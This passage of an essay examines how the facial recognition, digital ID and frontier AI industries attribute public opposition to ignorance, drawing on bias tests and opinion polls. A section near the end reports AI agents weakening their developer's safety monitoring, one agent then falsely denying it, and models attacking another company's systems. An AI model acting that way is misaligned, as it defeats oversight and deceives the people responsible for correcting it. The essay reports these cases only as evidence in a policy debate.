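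### The ACLU's test and Amazon's

The third myth on the association's list is that facial recognition has an inherent racial bias that justifies a complete ban. Many critics relied on a test that the ACLU ran in 2018. By the association's account, the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare 25,000 arrest photographs with pictures of the 535 members of Congress. The software falsely matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. Eleven of the 28 (about 40%) were people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress.

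The association objected that the ACLU had set the threshold at 80%. That figure is a similarity score, not an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, and raising it makes the software miss more true ones. Amazon repeated the test at 99% with 850,000 photographs and got no false matches with members of Congress. Since a larger collection contains more lookalikes, getting no false matches from one 34 times as large is good evidence that the threshold accounted for most of the ACLU's result.

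Amazon's 99% threshold does less to answer the worry about policing. The ACLU said that it had used the software's default setting, which a police department might also leave unchanged. The association itself wrote that police sometimes have good reasons to lower the threshold, for instance when their only picture is a bad one. In its answer to the second myth, it also described police asking for a fixed number of top-scoring photographs. That kind of search needs no threshold, so Amazon's 99% would not protect anyone in it.

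### Two kinds of error

Six months after *Face Facts*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a much larger test, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18 million government photographs of 8.5 million people. Rates of false negatives, in which the software fails to link two pictures of the same person, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. False positive rates often differed by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. In American police mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians, raised for Black and Asian people, and higher for women than for men.

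The association had written that newer algorithms were at least as accurate for African Americans as for other groups. This was defensible under its definition of accuracy in a police search, which was the chance that the software finds the matching photograph. That definition counts only false negatives, and Black and white people had the fewest of those in NIST's mugshot tests. But false positives are the errors that put innocent people in jail. An ordinary reader would have assumed that a figure like "99.8 percent accurate" covered both kinds of error, and the association had itself warned that specialist vocabulary confuses people.

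NIST's results supported the industry on other points. The researchers found no detectable difference in false positives between groups for some developers' highly accurate search algorithms, and Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, notes that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. So the bias is not inherent in the technology. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that error rates for each group depend heavily on whose photographs the developers used. Grother and colleagues also complained that critics kept citing two studies of software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising someone.

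In a follow-up paper, the Security Industry Association (2020) stressed that false match rates in NIST's data could be below 1% however large the differences between groups. That is more reassuring for a phone, which compares two faces, than for a police search, which compares one face with many. If each comparison had a one in 10,000 chance of a false match, a single search of the 1.6 million mugshots that NIST used would produce about 160 false matches, unless the police set a stricter threshold.

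Grother and colleagues at NIST also doubted the association's main defence, that a person makes the final choice. They wrote that when police ask for a fixed list of candidates, differences between algorithms stop mattering and the outcome depends entirely on the human reviewer. They cited evidence that people are often poor at the task and that the reviewer's own race and sex affect the result.

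### The British police database

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* (2025). The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers photographed 401 people, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 police photographs. The researchers also ran searches with each person's own picture removed, so that the correct result was no match.

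| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned (everyone) | White people | Asian people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong candidate in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, compared with 0.4% for Black men and about 0.04% for white people. The laboratory had photographed only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% figure is rough, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The people at risk are those already in the database, because the software may offer them to a detective as suspects. At 0.90, the software returned no wrong candidates from any group. With no threshold, it ranked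 the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, although most of the pictures were much clearer than typical security camera footage.

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (2025) that forces had successfully pressed to keep a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the privacy regulator, a deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular dealings with the Home Office and police. DIGIT reported that police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

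The software's maker, Cognitec, deserves some defence. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* (2025) notes that the tested version dates from 2020 and that the company has updated it several times. The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Critics who said in 2019 that facial recognition could never treat groups equally were probably wrong, but those who said that police would use unequal systems, and that the public would be slow to hear of it, were right.

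### Portland, Massachusetts and the polls

A second trade body, the International Biometrics + Identity Association (IBIA), directly accused legislators of ignorance. In 2020 Portland, Oregon, was considering bans on the use of facial recognition by public bodies and private businesses. The IBIA told the city that its draft relied on a definition of the technology that neither science nor experts supported, according to Biometric Update's *Portland face biometrics ban proposal reflects basic misunderstanding of the technology*. The draft covered software that "characterises" faces as well as software that identifies them. The IBIA replied that nobody can infer emotion, patriotism or criminal inclinations from a mathematical template of a face, and that lumping such claims together with recognition would prevent an informed discussion.

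The distinction is real, and NIST had drawn it too. But a council can understand it and still want to ban both, and banning software that claims to read a person's character from their face seems reasonable. The IBIA made a stronger point when it accused the city of ignoring NIST's findings on the best algorithms. Portland passed its bans that September.

The IBIA had already given a different account of the opposition in 2019, when Massachusetts legislators proposed a moratorium. It told them that the root concern of privacy advocates and the general public was surveillance, not the technology itself, and urged them to decide when surveillance should be allowed. Yet Biometric Update's *IBIA combats rhetoric in comments on proposed Massachusetts facial recognition ban* reports that in the same comments the IBIA's director warned of rhetoric "designed to stoke irrational fear of a misunderstood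 technology". The two statements are hard to reconcile. If people object to the police following them around a city, proof that the software works well will not reassure them, because accurate software makes it easier to follow them.

Neither association claimed that most Americans were afraid. *Face Facts* lists as its fifth myth that Americans fear facial recognition and want strict limits, and cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in which only 26% wanted the federal government to limit it strictly. The share fell to 18% if the limits would reduce public safety. The IBIA cited a poll by NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, in which a large majority in Massachusetts supported police use. Groups friendly to the industry ran both surveys, and people who don't want strict limits may still want some. But many Americans did support police use, so when the industry spoke of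 myths and irrational fear, it was mainly describing campaigners, journalists and the politicians who listened to them.

### The British identity card

In Britain the government, rather than a trade body, made the case for biometrics. From about 2002 ministers planned a compulsory national identity scheme. According to the New Statesman (2005), people would have to attend an appointment with a clerk to record their irises, a fingerprint and a photograph, and pay a fee of £85. Those who failed to attend could be fined up to £2,500. Parliament passed the Identity Cards Act in March 2006.

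Martin and Whitley (2007), in *Managing Public Expectations of Technological Systems*, argue that ministers kept attention on the card because cards are familiar. Critics were more worried about the National Identity Register behind it, a central database that would log every check of a person's identity. German law forbade a central database of this kind, and France kept the fingerprints for its identity cards on paper. Officials complained about a "regular dripfeed of misleading commentary" in the press, but the government refused to publish its own reviews of the project, so it was partly responsible if people knew little about the scheme.

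Some of the scheme's critics were well informed. John Daugman, an iris recognition expert whom the government had once asked for evidence supporting the scheme, said publicly in 2007 that he doubted it would work. Officials dismissed his concerns, citing their own experts.

Martin and Donovan (2014), in *New Surveillance Technologies and Their Publics*, studied the arguments over the UK identity card scheme, which a new government abandoned in 2010. For at least eight years, they write, officials portrayed biometrics as easy to understand and readily accepted. The public did often understand the technology poorly, as the deficit model would suggest. But the groups that understood it best often found it least acceptable, and those that lacked knowledge were not the main source of opposition.

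Martin and Donovan analysed what officials and their opponents said and how they described each other. This kind of discourse analysis can show that some opponents were well informed and that officials left them out of their picture of the public, which is enough to refute a claim that only the ignorant objected. It can't show how common informed opposition was, or that learning about biometrics turned people against the scheme, because people who already disliked identity cards had a reason to read about iris scans.

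### Digital ID, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that everyone working in Britain would need a digital identity document by 2029. Eastern Eye's *Digital ID plans spark row amid far-right misinformation* (2025) reports that support fell from 53% to 31% after the announcement and that a petition against the plan drew nearly three million signatures. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that there had been "a lot of misinformation" and "scaremongering", according to PoliticsHome's *There is Lots Of Misinformation And Scaremongering About Digital ID* (2025). In a December debate the minister Josh Simons promised to "debunk some of the nonsense and myths" (Hansard, *Digital ID Debate*, 2025).

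Ministers' complaints about false claims had some basis. AFP's *UK far-right figures stoke digital ID fears with unproven claims* (2025) reports warnings that the government would use the ID to store vaccination records and carbon footprints and to limit access to food and flights. PoliticsHome reported that the BBC apologised after a comedy programme wrongly said that a company run by Tony Blair's son had won a contract for the scheme. But the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, also made a false claim when she said, on the day of the announcement, that all UK citizens would have to have the ID. Full Fact judged this incorrect in *Will 'all UK citizens' have to have digital ID?* (2025), because people who were not looking for work would not need one.

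The fall in support doesn't show how many people believed a false claim and how many understood the plan and disliked it. Noah Law, a Labour MP, thought the government was too passive about misinformation, but he also told PoliticsHome that it had to separate myths from "genuine and reasonable privacy concerns". The plan did make the ID compulsory, at least for workers, until Starmer dropped that requirement in January 2026 after the public backlash. In March the government started what it called a national conversation, according to Hansard's *Digital ID* (2026).

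The incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, still scrapped the digital ID scheme in July, and a spokesperson said the money and time would go to problems such as the cost of living, according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026). The official budget watchdog had estimated that the scheme would cost about £1.8 billion over three years. Private companies still check people's identities digitally, and Burt (2026), in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*, reported in September that their certified services were close to becoming mandatory.

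## Frontier AI: opposition described as the work of "doomers" and bad messaging

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans say they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% are more excited than concerned. The 2026 figures come from a survey of 3,488 adults that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, conducted in late June. The table gives the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

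| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought this kind of AI to a mass audience, at the end of November 2022. In the spring of 2023, several prominent researchers warned publicly that AI could end humanity. The rise could therefore reflect what people saw AI do, what they heard about it, or both.

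Since 2023, executives have complained loudly about doom-laden warnings, but the national level of concern has hardly changed. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, which is odd if the same warnings were frightening everyone. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

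Concern about AI doesn't necessarily mean opposition to it, since most adults under 30 use chatbots. Pew also ran its survey before the alarming events of that summer and autumn, so it can't show how people reacted to them.

### Andreessen's "moral panic"

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, gave the industry's fullest explanation of this concern in June 2023. He told an interviewer that he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

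Andreessen (2023) argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that every important technology since electric lighting had set off a moral panic, which he called "a social contagion". He acknowledged that some technologies had done harm and that a panic might start from a legitimate concern, but he thought panic inflated the concern and made serious problems harder to address.

He then divided the people calling for regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". Economists took these names from American alcohol prohibition, which sincere religious reformers supported and which made smugglers rich. Andreessen's Baptists truly believe that AI may kill everyone. His Bootleggers include chief executives who want rules that would keep out smaller competitors. He was also suspicious of academics and campaigners who study the risks of AI for a living, writing that "They are paid to be doomers."

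The historical part of the argument is weak. Andreessen relied on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, why those people did not appear in the archive. A collection of false alarms cannot show how often alarms are false. A fair count would also include the critics who doubted the *Reactor Safety Study*'s accident estimates before Three Mile Island.

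Andreessen's argument about money applies equally to an investor in AI companies. Jacobs also objected to one of Andreessen's examples, a Stanford project that had looked for both benefits and dangers of AI and had found both.

### Huang, Lehane and Zuckerberg

"Doomer" is a dismissive label for people who warn that AI could cause catastrophe. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run most frontier AI, used the term repeatedly in 2026. In January he said on a podcast that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative", TechSpot reported. He conceded that it would be too simple to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely. But he complained that 90% of the messaging was pessimistic, which he thought was scaring people away from the investments that would make AI safer. He called chief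 executives who ask for more regulation "deeply conflicted".

Huang came closest to the deficit model in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), held just after his speech at Nvidia's 2026 conference. He said that people were inventing stories to frighten "policy makers who don't understand technology very well", and that the stories helped those telling them to raise money or win regulation that suited them. He worried about AI's falling popularity in American polls because he feared that other countries would adopt the technology faster. He distinguished honest warnings from rhetoric meant to scare, but did not say how to tell them apart.

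In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in May, Huang also said that people who warn of an AI apocalypse mean to help, but that it would be "hurtful" if they discouraged graduates from going into software engineering and the country then needed more engineers than ever. He may well be right about the harm a mistaken forecast would do, but someone still has to show that the forecast is mistaken.

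Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, put more of the blame on the industry. He spoke in April 2026, shortly after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. *AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’ talking about AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Lehane criticised two extremes: people who promise that everyone will soon live by the beach and paint watercolours, and "doomers" with "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He said that AI companies had to explain better why the technology would be good for people and their families.

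Blaming bad messaging is the mildest form of the deficit framing. GMO Answers had used it in 2013, when its organisers conceded that seed companies had explained their products badly. People who use this framing blame the company, but they still assume that the public would welcome AI if somebody explained it properly.

Lehane also said that some ideas about AI have consequences. He had some grounds, since the authorities had found a manifesto in which the suspect warned that AI would make humanity extinct. NonZero Newsletter reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, read the suspect's posts and concluded that rhetoric about existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. Someone had also fired thirteen shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a sign reading "no data centers". That attacker's stated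 objection was to data centres rather than to the risk of extinction. The suspect's violence also does not show that the arguments he believed are wrong.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published in August, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he was surprised to find the talk of many AI developers "so filled with doom". He did not understand why people who thought AI would eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. His complaint was about rival companies, and he hardly mentioned public ignorance. He listed job losses, cyberattacks, biological weapons, government surveillance and the loss of human control among the concerns that Meta takes seriously. He disagreed mainly about the remedy. He wanted everyone to have AI, and thought that people who consider it too dangerous to share would concentrate power in a few hands.

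Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. In *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, Wilkins (2026) accused Zuckerberg and other executives of trying to use cheerful messages to fix a backlash that AI itself had caused.

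That is fair to much of the essay, which describes personal agents and family baking, but less fair to the passage on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. In that passage, Zuckerberg promised towns what he called a community compact, with local jobs, money for schools and new power supplies. He cited teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, who received a $50,000 bonus out of the tax revenue from Meta's data centre. A company that believed its neighbours were merely ignorant would have no need to offer them money, so Zuckerberg seems to accept that they have interests Meta has to meet.

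### Data centres, advertising and claims of foreign influence

Local opposition to data centres has cost the industry more than any warning about extinction has. Opponents blocked or delayed 48 projects worth over $150 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Paul Argenti, who teaches corporate communication at Dartmouth College, there blamed the general backlash against AI partly on poor communication. In *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash*, an opinion piece on a conservative news site, Miller (2026) asked why companies were doing nothing to explain themselves.

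*The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) describes a network of groups that technology executives fund. One of them, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors and says it has $50 million in reserve. "Data centers are not evil," it wrote in one social media post. Another, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers include Andreessen's firm. Two further committees support friendly candidates, one for each main party. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that top technology executives were also paying for advertisements to change public opinion of data centres.

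On the other side, Anthropic, an AI company that favours more regulation, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

Hiding a sponsor is more revealing than advertising. Firms advertise even to people who understand their products, so advertising doesn't prove that a company believes the deficit model. SEJ's *The Data Center Industry's PR Blitz Is Backfiring* (2026) reports that a front group praised the benefits of data centres without disclosing its backer. If people object because they distrust the company, a hidden sponsor gives them another reason to distrust it. Ketchum's ghost-written answers about GM crops had the same weakness. The publicity won over few local electorates, since voters rejected data centres in nearly every ballot measure on the subject in November 2026.

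Some supporters of data centres have claimed that foreign governments are behind the opposition. In Utah, hundreds of people protested after county commissioners approved the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data centre campus. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the project's lead investor, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit, according to Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*.

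A more careful version of the claim came from Alethea, a company that tracks online influence campaigns. It found that pro-Russian accounts, Chinese state media and Iranian outlets had all circulated material critical of American data centres. The New York Times reported the findings in July. Richards checked the examples and concluded that most were foreigners reposting or translating real American journalism, such as a public television report with thermal images of data centres and Reuters reporting on electricity costs. Alethea didn't dispute this. It told Richards that foreign actors often don't need to invent falsehoods, and that it had not tried to measure any effect on opinion.

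Richards's opinion piece plainly sides with the protesters, but Alethea's replies concede the main point. A Russian account may have bad motives for sharing a true report about electricity bills, but the report does not misinform the people who read it. Some falsehoods do circulate, including on pages that Richards found concerning and that appear to be run from Bangladesh. Opponents of data centres worry about this too. Resilience's *Communities are winning the fight against AI data centers* (2026) warned local campaigners that disinformation could divide them, and urged them to keep to facts and shared concerns.

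### Trump's "hoax"

President Donald Trump gave the harshest version of the industry's explanation on 14 September 2026. In a series of social media posts, he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX" and said only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) noted that he compared these fears to warnings about climate change, which he has also dismissed.

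That day Trump phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that the robots would not be taking over. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) traced the idea of a manufactured panic to Trump's allies in the technology industry. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation).

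If the warnings about AI were a hoax, someone would have to gain from them, yet Trump himself asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He treated such calls as evidence of poor business sense, but a simpler explanation is that some of the leaders are worried. By early November he was telling reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

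### Amodei's "crisis of trust"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that AI is unpopular and that this matters, but he rejects this explanation. In a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Amodei wrote that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and not mainly warnings from AI leaders. He argued that ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", for reasons that go back decades. He thought a glossy marketing campaign would not help. Most people now see the promise that AI will cure cancer as a deception, he wrote, and what would work is "actually curing cancer".

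Amodei is an interested party too. He is among the people Huang and others blame, and an explanation that reaches back decades shifts blame away from him. He has made some of the most frightening forecasts, including one that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Altman has called Amodei's warnings "fear-based marketing". Critics who use that phrase mean that a company advertises its product's power by calling it dangerous. They also point out that Anthropic keeps building the technology it warns about.

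The Pew figures only modestly support Amodei. National concern has been flat since 2023 even though he and others have issued many more warnings, so the warnings can't have had a large and steady effect on everyone. But more Americans now expect AI to destroy jobs, and his forecasts about jobs got the most attention. Opinion might have shifted anyway as young people looked for work. Whatever his motives, Amodei also admitted that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises, and said that critics should attack them for that. Few of the statements by nuclear, seed or biometrics companies contain a similar admission.

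### When the specialists are the ones who worry

In the disputes over nuclear power and GM food, industries could usually claim that most specialists agreed with them about safety. The claim was often right, and it made ignorance a natural explanation for public dissent. AI companies can't make this claim as easily because specialists are divided. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind today's AI, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and Amodei signed it too. Other leading researchers think the danger is remote, but ignorance of neural networks can't plausibly explain Hinton's concern.

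In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Posts about his resignation drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The head of alignment science at Anthropic, whose team studies how to make AI do what people intend, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Days later, Amodei called for slower development. Altman supported him and wrote that American competition should never justify recklessness.

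Executives who want to dismiss the concern therefore have to explain away people who know as much as they do. In 2023, Andreessen conceded that some believers in catastrophe had helped to invent the technology, but suggested that they were boasting about the importance of their work, were in it for the money, or belonged to something like a cult. Huang talks about fundraising and regulatory capture, and Sacks about a coordinated operation. All of them describe the public as misled, but they say more about the motives of the people they blame than about what the public fails to know.

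They may also be wrong to blame doomers, because most people had not been repeating the doomers' message. Axios observed that until that September much of the backlash was about tangible costs such as lost jobs, faked videos, power bills and data centres. A resident who fears a higher electricity bill did not get that fear from a theory of superintelligence, and would presumably still have it if the doomers stopped talking.

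### Testing "science fiction"

Andreessen wrote that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and he asked people who predicted catastrophe for a testable hypothesis. One modest hypothesis is that capable AI systems will sometimes act against their operators' wishes and sometimes conceal it.

Events in 2026 confirmed the public's concern about risk. In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was shelving a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to a count in Fortune, by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken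 the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents had then falsely denied doing so.

An AI agent doesn't have to be alive or hate anyone to remove whatever stands in its way. It may do so because it pursues an assigned task too stubbornly. OpenAI said that the weakening of its monitors might be "benign" over-persistence, although it had no satisfying explanation. Andreessen was therefore wrong to argue that software can't be dangerous unless it comes alive, and the claim that worries about control are science fiction is also wrong.

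But these incidents fall far short of human extinction. OpenAI found and published many of them itself, and it held back a model that failed its tests, as a company with working safeguards should. The incidents show that the first step in the doomers' argument is real, but the later steps, in which such systems become powerful enough to defeat every human response, remain a forecast.

### Testing "imminent doom"

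Some forecasts about AI have failed. Around the turn of the century, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and an AI that improved itself beyond human control by about 2020. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still training and hiring them.

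Lehane had a point when he said that people had predicted extreme things that "haven't come to fruition". Angelo found some support for him in a study of 6,000 executives that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026. The great majority had seen little effect from AI on their operations. Angelo also found support in American unemployment, which was 4.3% in March. The two forecasts about office work that Angelo cited may still prove wrong, but neither had reached its deadline when Lehane spoke. Amodei's runs to about 2030, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had allowed up to eighteen months for AI to automate most white-collar tasks.

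Forecasts of extinction are harder to check. If the chance of catastrophe over a decade is 10%, spread evenly, the chance in any one year is about 1%, so a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence for or against the forecast. Nuclear engineers had the same trouble with rare accidents.

In September 2026 Amodei made a statement that is easier to check, writing that he worried a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. If nothing like that looks possible by autumn 2027, his critics could fairly point that out, though he could reply that he had only described a worry.

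### The campaigners' own deficit model

Like the industry, people who campaign about the dangers of AI often attribute public attitudes to ignorance, but they think people are too calm and would worry more and demand action if they knew more. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for general readers, hoping that an argument long familiar to specialists would persuade the public to support an international halt.

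ControlAI, a British campaign group, has applied the deficit model to politicians. In 2025 Leticia García, who worked for the group, described meetings with more than 70 lawmakers, few of whom knew much about the risks of advanced AI. About a third of them later supported the campaign. This is weak support for the model, because the lawmakers who agreed to meet may already have been inclined to listen, the group was reporting its own results, and it had told them one side of a disputed question.

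Campaigners have one argument that seed companies lacked. AI companies work with new models for weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months ahead. Axios wrote that an office manager who uses AI as a better search engine and an Anthropic researcher who watches unreleased systems all day live in two different realities. The public does lack this information, because the companies have not released it. When Coxon resigned, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wrote that he hoped such warnings would help his colleagues understand the need to regulate.

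People who learn what a researcher knows may not reach the researcher's conclusion, and the researcher's colleagues often don't. Campaigners also risk overlooking existing concern. By June 2026 half the country was more worried than excited about AI, and many of those people were thinking about their jobs or power bills. Telling them that they don't understand the real danger is a poor way to begin. A nuclear engineer in the 1980s said much the same to people who worried about reactors but not about driving.

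## The case that opposition rests on missing or false knowledge

Many people with nothing to sell, including many scientists, share the industries' view that the public knows too little about science. In Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015), 84% of the American scientists surveyed called the public's limited knowledge of science a major problem, and three-quarters named too little science teaching in schools as a major reason for it.

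In its strongest form, the industries' argument is that specialists have studied the evidence for years and consider the technology safer than the public does, and that people who have studied something are more likely to be right about it. The industries add that campaigners, authors and rival businesses make money from some of the false claims in circulation, and that most people have neither the time nor the training to check them. On this view, the resulting fear can harm people, because a country that rejects a safe technology still needs food and electricity and may get them in a more dangerous way. Anyone who knows the facts therefore has a duty to correct the record.

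Much of this is true in particular cases. The argument is weakest when it infers, from the fact that specialists disagree with the public, that the public disagrees because it lacks knowledge. That inference is far stronger for GM food than for AI.

### How far specialists and the public disagree

In August 2014, Pew Research Center interviewed 2,002 American adults by phone. Over the next two months, 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, answered many of the same questions online. The two groups disagreed more about GM food than about any of the other twelve issues. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar comparison for AI, between 5,410 adults and 1,013 people who had written or presented work at AI conferences. The table gives the percentage of each group who agreed.

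| Statement | Specialists | US public | Surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM foods are generally safe to eat | 88 | 37 | Aug–Oct 2014 |
| The country should build more nuclear power plants | 65 | 45 | Aug–Oct 2014 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over 20 years | 73 | 23 | Aug–Oct 2024 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39 | 64 | Aug–Oct 2024 |
| The government will probably regulate AI too little rather than too much | 56 | about 60 | Aug–Oct 2024 |

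The AI figures reached a wider audience in April 2026 through the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. Journalists focused on the 50-point gap between 73% and 23%. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* described it as a gap over the long-term effect "on jobs", but the question was about how people do their jobs. A translator could enjoy having software write the first draft and still expect half the profession to be out of work. The gap was 25 points on the number of jobs, and only 19% of the specialists expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

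Wording affects answers about GM food too. In 2014, 57% of people called it unsafe when they had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe". Pew Research Center (2016) let people say first that they weren't sure, and about a quarter did. It then asked those people which way they leaned. On the 2016 question, 39% said GM food was worse for their health, 48% said it was no different, and 10% said it was better. Many of the people who had called GM food unsafe two years earlier may never have given it much thought. By 2018 the share who thought it was worse had risen to 49%, according to Pew Research Center.

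Poll results on nuclear power depend heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that 59% of Americans wanted more plants in spring 2025, up from 43% five years earlier. That is close to the 65% of scientists who wanted more in 2014, although scientists' support may also have risen since then. In March 2026, 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). Gallup found that spring that 53% opposed a plant in their own area, while Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026) found that 77% favoured nuclear energy in general.

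Bisconti also says that a lack of public information remains a major challenge for the nuclear industry. If both findings are right, most Americans have come to favour nuclear energy without learning much about it. They are also unlikely to have learned enough about reactors between 2020 and 2025 to explain a 16-point rise in support.

Facial recognition has no comparable figure, and one would be hard to produce even with a good survey. Error rates depend on the algorithm, the threshold and the pictures, so there is no single accuracy rate for engineers to agree on. The main public argument is about whether the police should search for faces at all, and knowing how the software works doesn't settle that. Specialists have also joined the critics. In June 2020 the American policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional body for computer scientists, urged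 governments and companies to suspend uses of facial recognition that could harm people's rights.

### Two falsehoods

Séralini's 2012 rat study is the industry's best example of a damaging false claim. The team divided 200 rats into twenty groups of ten and followed them for two years. Only two groups, one male and one female, ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. The rest ate GM maize, drank water containing the herbicide Roundup, or both.

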